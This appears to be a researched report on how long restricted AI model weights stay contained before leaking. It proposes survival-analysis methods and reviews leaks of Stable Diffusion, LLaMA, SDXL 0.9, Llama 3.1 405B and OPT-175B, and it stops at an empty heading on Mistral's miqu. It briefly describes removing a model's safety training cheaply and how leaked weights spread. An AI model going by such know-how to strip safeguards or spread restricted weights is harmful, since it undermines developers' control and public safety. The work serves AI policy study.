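# How long restricted AI model weights stay contained before they become public

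## What a gated release is and how to time its containment

In a gated release of an AI model, the developer lets only approved people or organisations, called recipients, download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Developers do this when they want outsiders to run a model on their own computers but do not want everyone to have it. Restricted weights sometimes leak, meaning that someone posts them without authorisation where anyone can download them. The best-known case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to researchers on application in early 2023. Other gated models have stayed with their recipients for months or longer. The containment time of a release is the number of days from the first delivery of weights to a recipient until anyone can download them. Published accounts count those days in different ways, which can change the result severalfold.

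### Weights, gates and hosted access

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper on the risks and benefits of publishing models, defines weights as the numerical values that specify how a model turns an input, such as a line of text, into an output, such as an image. Training repeatedly adjusts these values, which are saved as a set of files. Anyone who has the files, plus the code that describes the model's structure and runs it, can use the model without the developer's help. With enough computing power, they can also train it further and change how it behaves.

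Under hosted access, the user never gets the model's weights. The model runs on servers that belong to the developer or a partner, and the user sends in requests and receives answers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) treats gating as a separate choice from hosting, since a developer can offer either hosted access or downloads to everyone or to a few. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a developer can update safety filters, revoke someone's access, monitor use or shut the model down while the weights stay on its own servers. The developer loses that control once a user has downloaded the weights. A restricted release that offers only hosted access, as some developers arranged in 2026, has no recipients in the sense used here and so no containment time.

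A gated download lets the developer choose who gets a copy but gives it very little control over what happens next. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because researchers share things within their own circles, and the developer cannot fully monitor whether a recipient lends out a password or sends the files to someone else. Solaiman still considers it a barrier because it makes sharing harder.

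A gate contains a model's weights only if somebody reviews the access requests and turns some of them down. Many releases that look gated have no such review. Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing models, lets a developer require an access request before a download, but according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, requests are approved automatically by default, so a user who shares a username and an email address gets the files at once. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the site, notes that this is often all a gate requires. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an openly licensed family of models, describes a gate that records the user's assent to an acceptable-use policy and was not built to keep the weights from the public. Such releases have a containment time of zero, and including them in a comparison would only add noise.

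Much of the literature on why developers gate releases is about misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Biological models have no refusals to remove. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that they do not represent a user's intent, so most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model, such as restricted access. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* names competition, as well as misuse, as a reason laboratories restrict their models.

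Other gates are meant to gain time. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes staged releases, in which the developer starts with limited access, looks for dangerous features, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that the risk is minimal. A developer may also want defenders, such as the people who repair vulnerable software, to have a powerful model before attackers do. In the model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), defenders have such a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries obtain an adequate substitute and before the planned public release. Commey's model leaves out leaks from the selected recipients, which are what containment time measures. If protection takes 60 days to deploy and the weights leak after ten, the defenders lose most of their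 head start.

A developer cannot reverse a leak. It can ask the sites that distribute the weights to stop, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that it cannot revoke the copies people already have, and that those people can pass them on directly. A torrent is a link that lets people download a large file in pieces from one another's computers, so no central host can take the file down. A quantised copy is smaller because it stores each weight with fewer bits. A model of 10 billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 5 at 4 bits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives takedowns somewhat more credit. It says that removing a model from the big platforms significantly hinders casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find a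 copy that someone has stored or reposted. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it.

### Choosing a start date and an end date

Medical statisticians time events with an established set of methods called survival analysis. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, advise researchers to define four things before they begin: the event, the unit of time, the starting point, and the risk set, meaning the cases that could still experience the event at a given moment. For gated models, days are an easy choice of unit, but accounts differ on the starting point and the event.

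The containment period could start with the announcement (the easiest date to find), the first approval of an applicant, or the first delivery of the files to a recipient. It could end with the first public post of the weights, however short-lived, the first copy that stays up, or the developer's official release.

In a hypothetical release, a developer announces a model on 1 March and opens an application form. It approves the first applicants on 5 March, and one of them downloads the weights on 8 March. On 20 March somebody uploads the files to a public hosting site, which removes them the same evening. A torrent appears on 26 March and stays up. The developer publishes the weights itself on 7 June.

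| Days counted from | to the first public post | to the first copy that stays up | to the official release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement (1 March) | 19 | 25 | 98 |
| First approval (5 March) | 15 | 21 | 94 |
| First delivery (8 March) | 12 | 18 | 91 |

The containment time for a single leak can therefore be anywhere from 12 to 98 days. Even without the last column, the range is 12 to 25 days, so a careless comparison could make one gate look twice as strong as another that held equally long.

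The best way to judge a gate is to count the days from first delivery to the first public post, which is 12 days in this example. The days before delivery measure how fast the developer handled applications, since no recipient had anything to leak yet. The choice of end date is more debatable. The reason to use the first post is that anyone who downloaded the files during the few hours it was up can post them again, as somebody presumably did in the example. But a post that almost nobody saw arguably doesn't make a model public, and early posts can be incomplete or fake. A reasonable rule is to count the first post only if it contained the real weights and strangers could download them, and to record the date of the first lasting copy as well. If the two dates are months apart, the second may well be more informative for someone who worries mainly about casual misuse.

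Published figures may all be right and still not be directly comparable, because they measure different things. Commey reports 264 days from announcement to publication of the weights for the largest version of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. The figure is eleven days for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Users had hosted access during those eleven days, but Commey's account mentions no recipients who held the weights, so the figure is a publication delay and not a measure of containment. Solaiman writes that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the initial hosted release, a count that doesn't start at the announcement. Commey recommends that release records track four milestones for each model: announcement, hosted availability, weight availability, and the date on which particular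 users can run it. A gated release needs two dates for weight availability, one for when the recipients get the weights and one for when everybody else does.

None of these dates accounts for private copying. A recipient can give the files to a friend weeks before anyone posts them, so containment time is an upper limit on how long only the approved recipients had the weights.

### Leak, release, replication, containment

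On any given day, a gated release is in one of four states: the weights are still contained, they have leaked, the developer has officially released them, or somebody has independently built an equivalent, which makes the gate moot. A leak and an official release both end the containment time, but only a leak is a failure of the gate. If the weights leak before the official release, as in the invented timeline, the case counts as a leak.

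Independent replication, in which someone without access to the restricted weights trains and publishes a model that does the same job, is harder to handle. The original weights are still secret, so they still count as contained, even though restricting them no longer withholds much. Gipiškis and colleagues describe this as a problem of disagreement between developers: if several hold equally capable restricted models and one releases its own without restriction, malicious actors can use that one. A developer can also hasten replication through what it publishes. Solaiman lists the technical paper, training code and configuration settings among the things that make a model easier to reproduce.

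Whether a replication is good enough depends on the task. Commey asks for an "adequate" substitute for a specified capability. For example, a model might be able to stand in for another at finding software vulnerabilities but not at carrying out an intrusion. A case record should therefore state which capabilities the replication can replace. The gate stops mattering as soon as any route delivers an adequate copy or substitute. Commey's simplest assumptions are that each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time and that the routes are independent, so their rates add up. If a leak alone would take two years on average and a replication alone would take one, the first of the two would arrive after an average of 1/(1/2 + 1) = 2/3 of a year, or eight months. A surge of public interest that prompts both a leak and a replication would break the independence assumption.

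Continued containment is the weakest of the four findings because it means only that nobody had reported a public copy by a stated date. Its strength depends on how hard people looked for one.

### Temporary and indefinite gates

A gate is temporary if the developer has already said it will release the model publicly, and indefinite if the developer has announced no date for public release. Hugging Face describes early access to research models before a wider release as a common use of its gates, so temporary gates are not rare.

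A leak through a temporary gate moves a planned release forward by days or weeks, while a leak through an indefinite gate overrides a decision to keep the weights restricted. People who know that a model is coming soon may have less reason to leak it, but recipients who know the same may guard it less carefully. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. Averaging temporary and indefinite gates together does, however, make gates look shorter-lived than they are, because no one can observe whether a gate that opens on day 14 would have held for 100 days.

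Whether a gate is labelled temporary has to depend on what the developer had said by the day of first delivery. Sorting cases by how they ended produces an error that statisticians call immortality bias. Alligon and colleagues recall a study which found that Academy Award winners lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. Winners had to stay alive long enough to win, and a reanalysis that allowed for this found no significant difference. Similarly, if "temporary" meant every gate that ended in an official release, the group would include only gates that had not leaked before that release, and temporary gates would look safer than they are. A later change of policy does not alter the label either. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Meta released Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, with openly downloadable weights on 18 July 2023, but that does not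 make the gate on the first model temporary.

### Releases that have not leaked yet

Many gated releases have not leaked by the time someone studies them. These cases are censored, meaning that only a minimum containment time is known. A model that recipients have held for 200 days without a leak might leak tomorrow or never. Leaving these cases out because they have no final containment time would discard the best evidence that gated releases can stay contained.

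Take five invented releases. Two leaked, on day 6 and day 10. The other three had not leaked when observation ended, on day 8, day 120 and day 400. Someone who keeps only the leaks gets an average of 8 days and concludes that no gate lasts beyond day 10. Someone who treats the end of observation as if it were a leak finds that two gates in five, or 40%, lasted beyond day 10. Both are too pessimistic. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, set out for cancer studies. Applied to gates, it gives the probability S(t) of containment beyond day t as a product over all the days up to t on which a leak occurred:

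S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here d is the number of leaks on that day, and n is the number of releases still contained and under observation just before it. On day 6, one of the five releases leaks, which gives 4/5. Another leaves observation on day 8, so it counts toward n on day 6 but not on day 10. On day 10, one of the remaining three leaks, which gives 2/3. The product is 8/15, or about 53%.

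Alligon and colleagues measured the error from dropping censored cases in a simulation of 1,000 cases, of which about 31% were censored on average. The true median was 25. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was 25.1, while dropping the censored cases gave 22.1. With most gates still closed, the error would be far larger. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical prediction, explains why using the example of patients. A patient followed only briefly is counted if he dies but dropped if he survives, so deaths make up a larger share of the remaining data.

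Clark and colleagues stress that the method requires censored cases, those that drop out of view, to be as likely to have the event later as cases that stay in. Gated models can violate this condition. If people stop checking on obscure models, and those models are also less likely to be leaked, the estimate will make containment look shorter than it is.

How to treat an official release depends on the question. For the chance that a particular gate will leak within 90 days, an official release on day 30 is a competing event, because it rules out a later leak. Treating it as ordinary censoring would assume that the model could still leak on day 60. In data on stem-cell transplants that Alligon and colleagues cite, the estimated five-year probability of relapse was 0.515 when the analysts treated death as censoring and 0.316 when they treated it as a competing event. For the question of how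 often leaks happen while a gate is closed, one may stop the count at the official release. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes the medical equivalent, a cause-specific analysis, in which other reasons for stopping a treatment count as censored.

### Why a list of famous leaks misleads

Gated releases that are missing from the data are a worse problem than censored cases, which are at least included. Leaks produce news stories, takedown requests and forum threads, but few people write about a research model that has stayed contained. Suppose that 20 developers each gate a model, and that four of the models leak within two weeks while 16 stay contained for a year. A search of news coverage will find the four leaks and perhaps one of the others. That sample would put the share of gates that fail within two weeks at 80%, when the true share is 20%. The Kaplan–Meier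 method cannot correct this because it uses only recorded cases. A list of famous leaks therefore understates containment time, probably by a lot.

The opposite bias is easier to miss. Someone who surveys the gates that are closed today will find the ones that have lasted and miss the ones that leaked before the survey began. Alligon and colleagues call this left truncation and show that ignoring it makes survival look longer than it is. Their remedy is to count a case as at risk only from the day observation of it began. For gated models, a better precaution is to list models from their release announcements, whether or not they leaked, and then find out what became of each one.

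Neither kind of list includes secret losses. Bengio and colleagues state that as of December 2025 there were no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft. This does not rule out undisclosed thefts, since a thief who keeps the weights for private use has no reason to announce the theft.

### What to write down for each case

A usable record starts with every date in the invented timeline, plus the dates of any replication and of the last check for a public copy. Some of these are hard to get, even from the developer. Hugging Face's access report for developers gives the times when each request was made and reviewed, but the listed fields do not include the download time, so the approval date may have to be used as the delivery date. For public posts, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on the same site, found that creation dates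 are accurate only after a certain cut-off, because all older models carry the same date, which the site filled in afterwards. When the exact day is uncertain, it is better to record a range of dates than to guess one.

A count of recipients should state what counts as one recipient and when recipients were given access. Hugging Face grants access to individual users, not to organisations, so a laboratory with ten approved members is ten recipients on the platform but may be counted as one in a press release. Timing matters because admitting 20 people in the first week and 2,000 in the third carries a different risk from admitting all 2,020 on the first day.

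The record should list file size and hardware needs separately, because file size limits how easily people can copy and post the weights, while hardware limits who can run them or check that a post is genuine. Hardware needs vary widely. Commey notes that the larger version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in 2025, runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. Since a quantised copy lowers both requirements, the record should also include which version the figures describe and when the first smaller copy appeared.

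Demand is the hardest item to measure. Download counts mostly become available after a model is public, when they partly reflect publicity from the leak. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, automated systems and repeated downloads also inflate the counts, while a large deployment may register as a single download. The number of applications for access before the leak is a better measure where the developer has disclosed it.

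Every figure also needs a note of who gave it, when, and whether they counted or estimated. A developer's own count of approved applicants should not be presented as the same kind of number as a journalist's "thousands". If a figure has no source, the field should stay empty.

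## Four releases that became public within about two weeks

Four well-known restricted models became public soon after outsiders first got copies, or just before an official launch. They were the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023, the image generator SDXL 0.9 in July 2023 and Meta's much larger language model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Stable Diffusion and LLaMA stayed contained for about a week at most, and SDXL 0.9 for about two weeks. Only the end date is public for Llama 3.1 405B, so its place in this group is a guess. Most of the dates come from news reports written within days of each leak, and some are less certain than they look.

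### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from written descriptions. The CompVis research group at LMU Munich and the company Runway led its development, and Stability AI, a London startup, supplied the computing power and publicised the result, so it is unclear which of them counts as the developer. According to the High Court of Justice's copyright and trade mark judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the first version's weights appeared on CompVis's Hugging Face pages, and Stability AI only linked to them.

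The judge quotes internal chats from the weeks before the release. On 26 July 2022 a collaborator asked why the team should not put out a later version straight away. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, replied "don't trust model checkpoint proliferation ahead of launch", and added that it would be fine afterwards. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Mostaque may have feared unauthorised copies, or just a confusing number of versions. On 8 August Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, warned that somebody could take the model without its safeguards, generate horrible images and post them under the name Stable Diffusion.

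The research release came on 10 August. In the *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI told researchers that Hugging Face would host the weights for them once they had access, and that it was working towards a public release "soon", so the restriction was meant to be temporary. The team gave access only to academic researchers who asked for it. The written terms let recipients use the weights only for research and barred them from passing the weights on, "directly or indirectly", without the authors' consent. Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, replaced these terms on the day of the public release, and the record of that change preserves the old wording.

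ActuIA, a French news site about AI, reported that Stability AI had announced access for about 1,000 researchers. That was the planned number, and far fewer could have downloaded the weights by the time of the leak. The other three cases lack even an approximate figure. Stability AI also mentioned more than 10,000 beta testers, who were making 1.7 million images a day, but they used a hosted version through the chat service Discord and did not receive the weights. Including them would make the number of recipients look about eleven times as large.

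The evidence for the date of the leak is thin. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to 17 August and says the model was reportedly leaked on 4chan, an anonymous message board, before its public release. The entry is about 4chan users who made pornographic fakes of celebrities with the model, so 17 August may be the date of the images rather than the leak. It also relies on a single TechCrunch article. ActuIA also reported a leak before the public release but gave no date. Strangers had the weights within seven days of the research release if the database is right, and within twelve days in any case, because CompVis published the weights on 22 August.

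Solaiman's figure for the same leak, 12 days after the first hosted release, does not settle the matter. Twelve days after 10 August is 22 August, the day of the public release. The figure fits a leak on 17 August only if hosted access began around 5 August, which is possible because the beta test was already running when the research release came.

The leaked model was close to the finished product. Approved researchers had access to versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* recommended version 1.4. Esser's notes show that versions 1.3 and 1.4 both continued training from version 1.2, for 195,000 and 225,000 steps respectively. Someone who had version 1.3 early therefore had little reason to wait for version 1.4. The files were also easy to share and run. The standard version 1.3 file on CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v-1-3-original* page is 4.27 GB, and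 the model ran on consumer graphics cards with under 10 GB of memory.

If the weights were public by 17 August, the developers lost at least five days of control. During those days they were still preparing a safety classifier, a program that detects and blocks offensive images. The classifier was on by default in the public package, but people who used the leaked weights had no such default. This was a small loss because, as ActuIA pointed out, users of the official version could switch the classifier off. In its announcement of 22 August, Stability AI said it had been working hard to ensure a safe and ethical release and did not mention the leak.

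### LLaMA, February and March 2023

Meta indefinitely restricted access to LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the largest takes up about 130 GB and all four together about 236 GB. According to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta began offering the models on 24 February 2023 to researchers who requested access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. Academics, industry laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society organisations could apply, and Meta promised to decide case by case.

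A week later the weights were on 4chan. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the torrent to Friday, 3 March. But Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* puts the post on Thursday, 2 March, at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time. Time zones do not explain the difference, because it was then Thursday morning in New York. Perhaps the link went up on Thursday, in a long-running 4chan thread about chatbots, and most people noticed it on Friday.

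The containment time is therefore at most six or seven days. It may well be shorter, because that count starts when applications opened, and Meta has not said when it approved the first applicant or when that person downloaded the files.

Reports also differ on what the first torrent contained. Tech Newsday lists only the smallest and largest models, whereas *Runaway LLaMA* describes a link to the entire package. This hardly affects the timing, because even the shorter list includes the most capable model. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to LLaMA's official page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save bandwidth.

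Nobody has publicly established whether an approved recipient posted the files. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in them a unique identifier meant for tracing leaks, and that Meta had taken no visible action days later. If the files did contain the identifier, Meta could probably have worked out whose copy it was. The company refused to discuss the leak's origin with The Verge. There may also have been more than one source. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the weights, said in an interview transcript he posted as shawwn (2023) that the copy he helped spread had come from Facebook, not from 4chan.

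In a statement to Vice for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak. It said it had shared LLaMA for research in the same way as its previous large language models, including OPT-175B. It acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and added that "we believe the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". "Circumvent" could refer to lying on the application form or to skipping it by using the torrent, and these would imply different weaknesses in the approval process.

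Meta was less guarded in its takedown requests. In one to GitHub, quoted by Vice, it came close to confirming the leak by describing a user's copy of LLaMA as an unauthorised distribution of its property. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta would continue its open research practices.

The most important gap in this record is the number of approved applicants. Vice, The Verge and CyberScoop all describe the approval process, but none of them reports how many people Meta had approved by 3 March. CyberScoop writes that Meta released LLaMA "fairly widely" to approved researchers, which is too vague to give an estimate. Later totals would not help much, because they would include people Meta approved after the leak. Anyone citing LLaMA as evidence that a leak becomes likely at a certain number of recipients would need to get that number from another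 source.

The takedown requests did not restore Meta's control over access. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users soon ran the largest model on a single data-centre graphics processor and the 13-billion version on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. More scrupulous researchers still felt bound by Meta's terms. A Stanford team that had built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, withheld its weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that this was the worst outcome because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. His description fits those first weeks, although it probably overstates how many malicious actors could use a raw model. The Verge stressed that LLaMA took considerable skill to set up and that Meta had not trained it for conversation.

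### SDXL 0.9, June and July 2023

Around 22 June 2023, Stability AI announced SDXL 0.9, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion that it published under its own name, and made the research weights available at once. Applicants had to log in to Hugging Face with an academic email address and request two models, a base model that generates the picture and a refiner that adds detail. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. The company said the restriction would last for a limited period while it collected feedback, and that an open release would follow in mid-July as version 1.0. The restriction on Stable Diffusion had also been temporary, but with a less definite end.

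Some people got access to the model by routes other than an academic address. Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models, kept a dated log of the release and noted that a number of testers and community creators had early access. Civitai also had a copy, which it had uploaded to its own site but was keeping closed until Stability AI gave permission. A count of approved academics, if Stability AI had published one, would therefore have understated how many people had access and left out those with the largest audiences for a new image model.

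On 6 July, about 14 days after the announcement, a 91.3 GB torrent appeared. The base model and the refiner together have 6.6 billion weights, which take up about 13 GB at 16 bits per weight, so the torrent probably contained several versions or file formats. Fake copies also circulated. Civitai warned its users about malicious files disguised as SDXL and told them to avoid the older .ckpt format, which can hide harmful code.

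Stability AI gave up most of the restriction within days. Civitai noted in its log for 9 July that anyone could now download version 0.9, still for research only, and that it had seen no official announcement of the change. Two days later Hugging Face required an application again, but every applicant got in. The sequence suggests that the leak prompted the change, since there was little point in turning people away from files they could get by torrent. But the company had always planned to open the model that month, and it may have just moved early.

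Version 1.0 came out on 26 July, eight days after the date Civitai had expected. The leak came 14 days after the announcement, the quiet opening after 17 days and version 1.0 after 34. The 34-day figure is the least useful measure of containment because version 1.0 is a different set of weights, but it is more relevant to what Stability AI lost. The company had wanted to refine the model before the public could run any version at home, and the leak cut that period short by 20 days.

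### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, about six times as many as the largest LLaMA model. Meta released it on 23 July 2024. That day, GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that a copy of almost 820 GB had leaked on 22 July through a Hugging Face repository and was also available through 4chan.

Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) gives a different size, about 763.84 G, but almost certainly describes the same file. Many programs count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes instead of a billion, and 763.84 of those larger units make 820 GB. The size also fits the model, because 405 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 810 GB. This match is good circumstantial evidence that the files were real, though weaker than Di Ferrante's direct comparison for LLaMA.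 Wallstreetcn dates the leak to the early morning of 23 July, when it was still 22 July in Europe and America.

The containment time in this case is unknown because Meta has not disclosed when its partners received the weights. Meta's launch announcement, which Notebookcheck reproduces, named AWS, Nvidia, Azure and Google Cloud among more than 25 partners with services ready on the first day. To serve a model of this size on launch day, a company almost certainly needs the weights beforehand, if only to test its systems. The partners could have held them for three days or for two months before the leak. The one day between the leak and the launch does not measure that period.

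Explanations of where the copy came from are unconfirmed. NewBeeNLP suggests in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* that the owner of a Hugging Face repository failed to make it private in time. Wallstreetcn repeats a claim that the leak came from GitHub pages belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but the same article also covers a leak of the model's test results, and the claim may refer to those rather than the weights. Wallstreetcn also raises the possibility that Meta leaked the model on purpose, as it had supposedly done with LLaMA, but offers no evidence that either leak was deliberate.

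If a partner owned the exposed repository, a recipient let the weights out, and the case is evidence about the risk of sharing them. If Meta's own staff owned it, the developer made the mistake, and the same thing could have happened without any recipients. Until somebody establishes who owned it, the case should not count as evidence on how many recipients a developer can safely have.

The leak was of little practical use to the public. At the download speed Wallstreetcn reported, around 14 megabytes a second, the whole file takes about 16 hours. Someone who started the evening before the launch would have finished around the time Meta officially released the same weights. Few people could have run the model anyway, because even at 5 bits per weight it takes up about 253 GB, far more than the memory of a consumer graphics card.

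### The four timelines compared

Three of the four restrictions were temporary, and the leaks ended them days or weeks early. Stable Diffusion leaked about five days before its public release, and Llama 3.1 405B leaked one day before. SDXL 0.9 leaked three days before its developer quietly opened the same weights and 20 days before the release of version 1.0. LLaMA was the only one of the four whose developer had decided to keep the weights restricted. Its weights had been available by torrent for more than four months when Meta openly released Llama 2 in July 2023.

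| | Stable Diffusion | LLaMA | SDXL 0.9 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate | Temporary | Indefinite | Temporary | Temporary |
| Approved recipients | Academic researchers; about 1,000 planned | Researchers, case by case; no figure | Researchers with an academic email address, plus testers and creators; no figure | Probably launch partners; no figure |
| Start of the count | 10 August 2022 (research release) | 24 February 2023 (applications open) | About 22 June 2023 (research weights announced) | Unknown |
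| First public copy | By 17 August 2022, on one report | 2 or 3 March 2023 | 6 July 2023 | 22 July 2024 |
| Containment time | At most 7 days; 12 if the report is wrong | At most 6 or 7 days | About 14 days | Unknown |
| Official public release | 22 August 2022 (version 1.4) | None planned | 9 July 2023 (version 0.9); 26 July 2023 (version 1.0) | 23 July 2024 |
| Size | 4.27 GB (version 1.3) | About 236 GB for all four models at 16 bits per weight | 91.3 GB (torrent) | About 820 GB |

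## Releases that stayed contained for months or longer

Before LLaMA, Meta had offered another large language model, OPT-175B, to applicants on similar terms in May 2022. It approved hundreds of recipients in the first twelve weeks, yet the first public copy probably didn't appear until the first half of 2023. A model from the French company Mistral, nicknamed miqu, leaked in January 2024 after a few customers had had it for at most four months. The restrictions on GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3 raise a different problem, because outsiders published comparable models while the restrictions were still in place.

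### OPT-175B and its 668 recipients

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of language models with 125 million to 175 billion weights, which Meta built to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta released the versions with up to 66 billion weights openly and restricted access only to the largest. The same kinds of applicants could request that model as could later request LLaMA. In its announcement of 3 May 2022, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI said it chose a non-commercial licence partly to prevent misuse. The announcement set no date for releasing the largest model publicly, so the restriction was indefinite.

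Unlike the developers of the four models that leaked quickly, Meta AI published a count of the recipients it had approved for OPT-175B. Its *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022), published on 26 July, 84 days after the announcement, reported more than 4,500 access requests. Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry research laboratories.

Meta had approved less than 15% of the access requests, but it had not necessarily refused the rest. It was admitting people gradually and gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from a matching institutional address and described their planned research in detail. It also checked each form by hand before sending a download link. This process was much stricter than the automatic approval that many models on Hugging Face use.

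The number of copies could have been lower or higher than 668. Some approved applicants may never have downloaded the files, but a university probably counted as one entity even if a dozen people there had access to its copy. The figure is also from a single day, when Meta was still approving applicants.

### When OPT-175B became public

At some point a Hugging Face user posted a converted copy that anyone could find. The file listing of Neko-Institute-of-Science, in *OPT-175B-NumPy*, as it stood in October 2024, dates the weights to "over 1 year ago", which puts the upload before October 2023. (NumPy is a widely used software library for handling large tables of numbers, and the copy stores the weights in its format.)

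The ten most recently updated models in the Neko-Institute-of-Science account's list go back to 24 June 2023, and OPT-175B is not among them. Unless the list was incomplete, OPT-175B must have been last updated, and therefore uploaded, by that date.

The earliest possible date is harder to establish. The page recommends running the model with FlexGen, a program that lets large language models run on modest hardware. On 21 February 2023, Willison's *FlexGen* described the program as a new development, so the recommendation is probably no older than that month. The weights could have been uploaded before the recommendation was added, although the listing gives both the same rough age. Neko-Institute-of-Science (2023) also posted converted LLaMA weights on 6 and 15 April 2023. This evidence is consistent with an upload in spring 2023 but does not confirm it.

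An earlier copy may have existed. On 3 October 2022, lbourdois (2022), in *Upload README.md with huggingface_hub*, proposed adding a description file to another user's repository called "opt-175b-resharded". The name suggests the full model, split into a different set of files. The proposal does not show whether the repository held any weights at that time, or whether the public could download them. If the weights were there and publicly downloadable, the access restrictions had failed within five months.

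There is, however, weak evidence that no copy of OPT-175B was public by March 2023. That month Vice described the LLaMA leak as the first of a major technology company's proprietary model, so its reporter presumably knew of no public copy of OPT-175B. But a copy could easily have gone unnoticed, since the NumPy version had only six "likes" on Hugging Face by October 2024 and the "resharded" repository had two.

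The start date is uncertain too. Meta has not said when the first recipient got the files, but it must have been between the announcement and the July count. Combining the possible dates gives the following numbers of days:

| Possible date of the first public copy | Days from the announcement (3 May 2022) | Days from the recipient count (26 July 2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 3 October 2022, if the "resharded" repository held public weights | At most 153 | At most 69 |
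| 21 February 2023, when FlexGen was new | 294 | 210 |
| 24 June 2023, the latest likely date for the NumPy copy | 417 | 333 |

The most plausible range is seven to fourteen months. The upper half is more likely than the lower half, because Meta is very unlikely to have approved all 668 recipients on the last day before it counted them. Calculations that use this case are best done with the full range, then repeated with the October date to see whether the answer changes much. Unless the earliest date is correct, OPT-175B stayed contained many times longer than LLaMA, which lasted one week.

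Nobody appears to have publicly compared the NumPy copy with Meta's original, as Di Ferrante did for LLaMA, but there is some circumstantial evidence that the copy is genuine. Alpa, a system for running large models across several machines, came with instructions for converting OPT-175B to the same format. The original comes in 992 pieces, and joining them takes up to about 700 GB of memory, twice the size of the model. The person who made the public copy needed about 600 GB of hard-disk space as a substitute for memory, which is roughly what a genuine conversion would require on a machine with too little memory. It is unknown where that person got the original files.

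### What outsiders could do without a copy

Few people could have run OPT-175B even if they had found its weights. According to Alpa, the model needed at least 350 GB of GPU memory, which could be supplied by four rented Amazon servers with eight GPUs each. Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, quoted in the newsletter article *GPT-Free*, said he would love to use OPT-175B but that few research laboratories had the infrastructure. FlexGen later made the model easier to run, at about the time the NumPy copy seems to have appeared.

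People could try OPT-175B without having the weights. Alpa's *Free, Unlimited OPT-175B Text Generation* let anyone send prompts to a hosted copy, with a warning that the service had no safety measures. Alpa's instructions link to this service and also tell readers to apply to Meta for the weights, so both options were available at the same time. Meta's application process therefore limited who held a copy but did little to limit who could generate text with the model. Researchers who needed weights, for instance to study a model's internal workings, could download the 66-billion-parameter version without applying.

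Some observers expected a leak from the start. In *We are releasing all of our models between*, a Hacker News discussion of the release, one commenter called a leak inevitable and predicted that the model would end up with criminals and scammers instead of the general public. The model did leak, but a forecast of a leak within weeks would probably have been wrong. The copy went up on a public website, where almost nobody paid attention to it.

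### Mistral's miqu, January 2024

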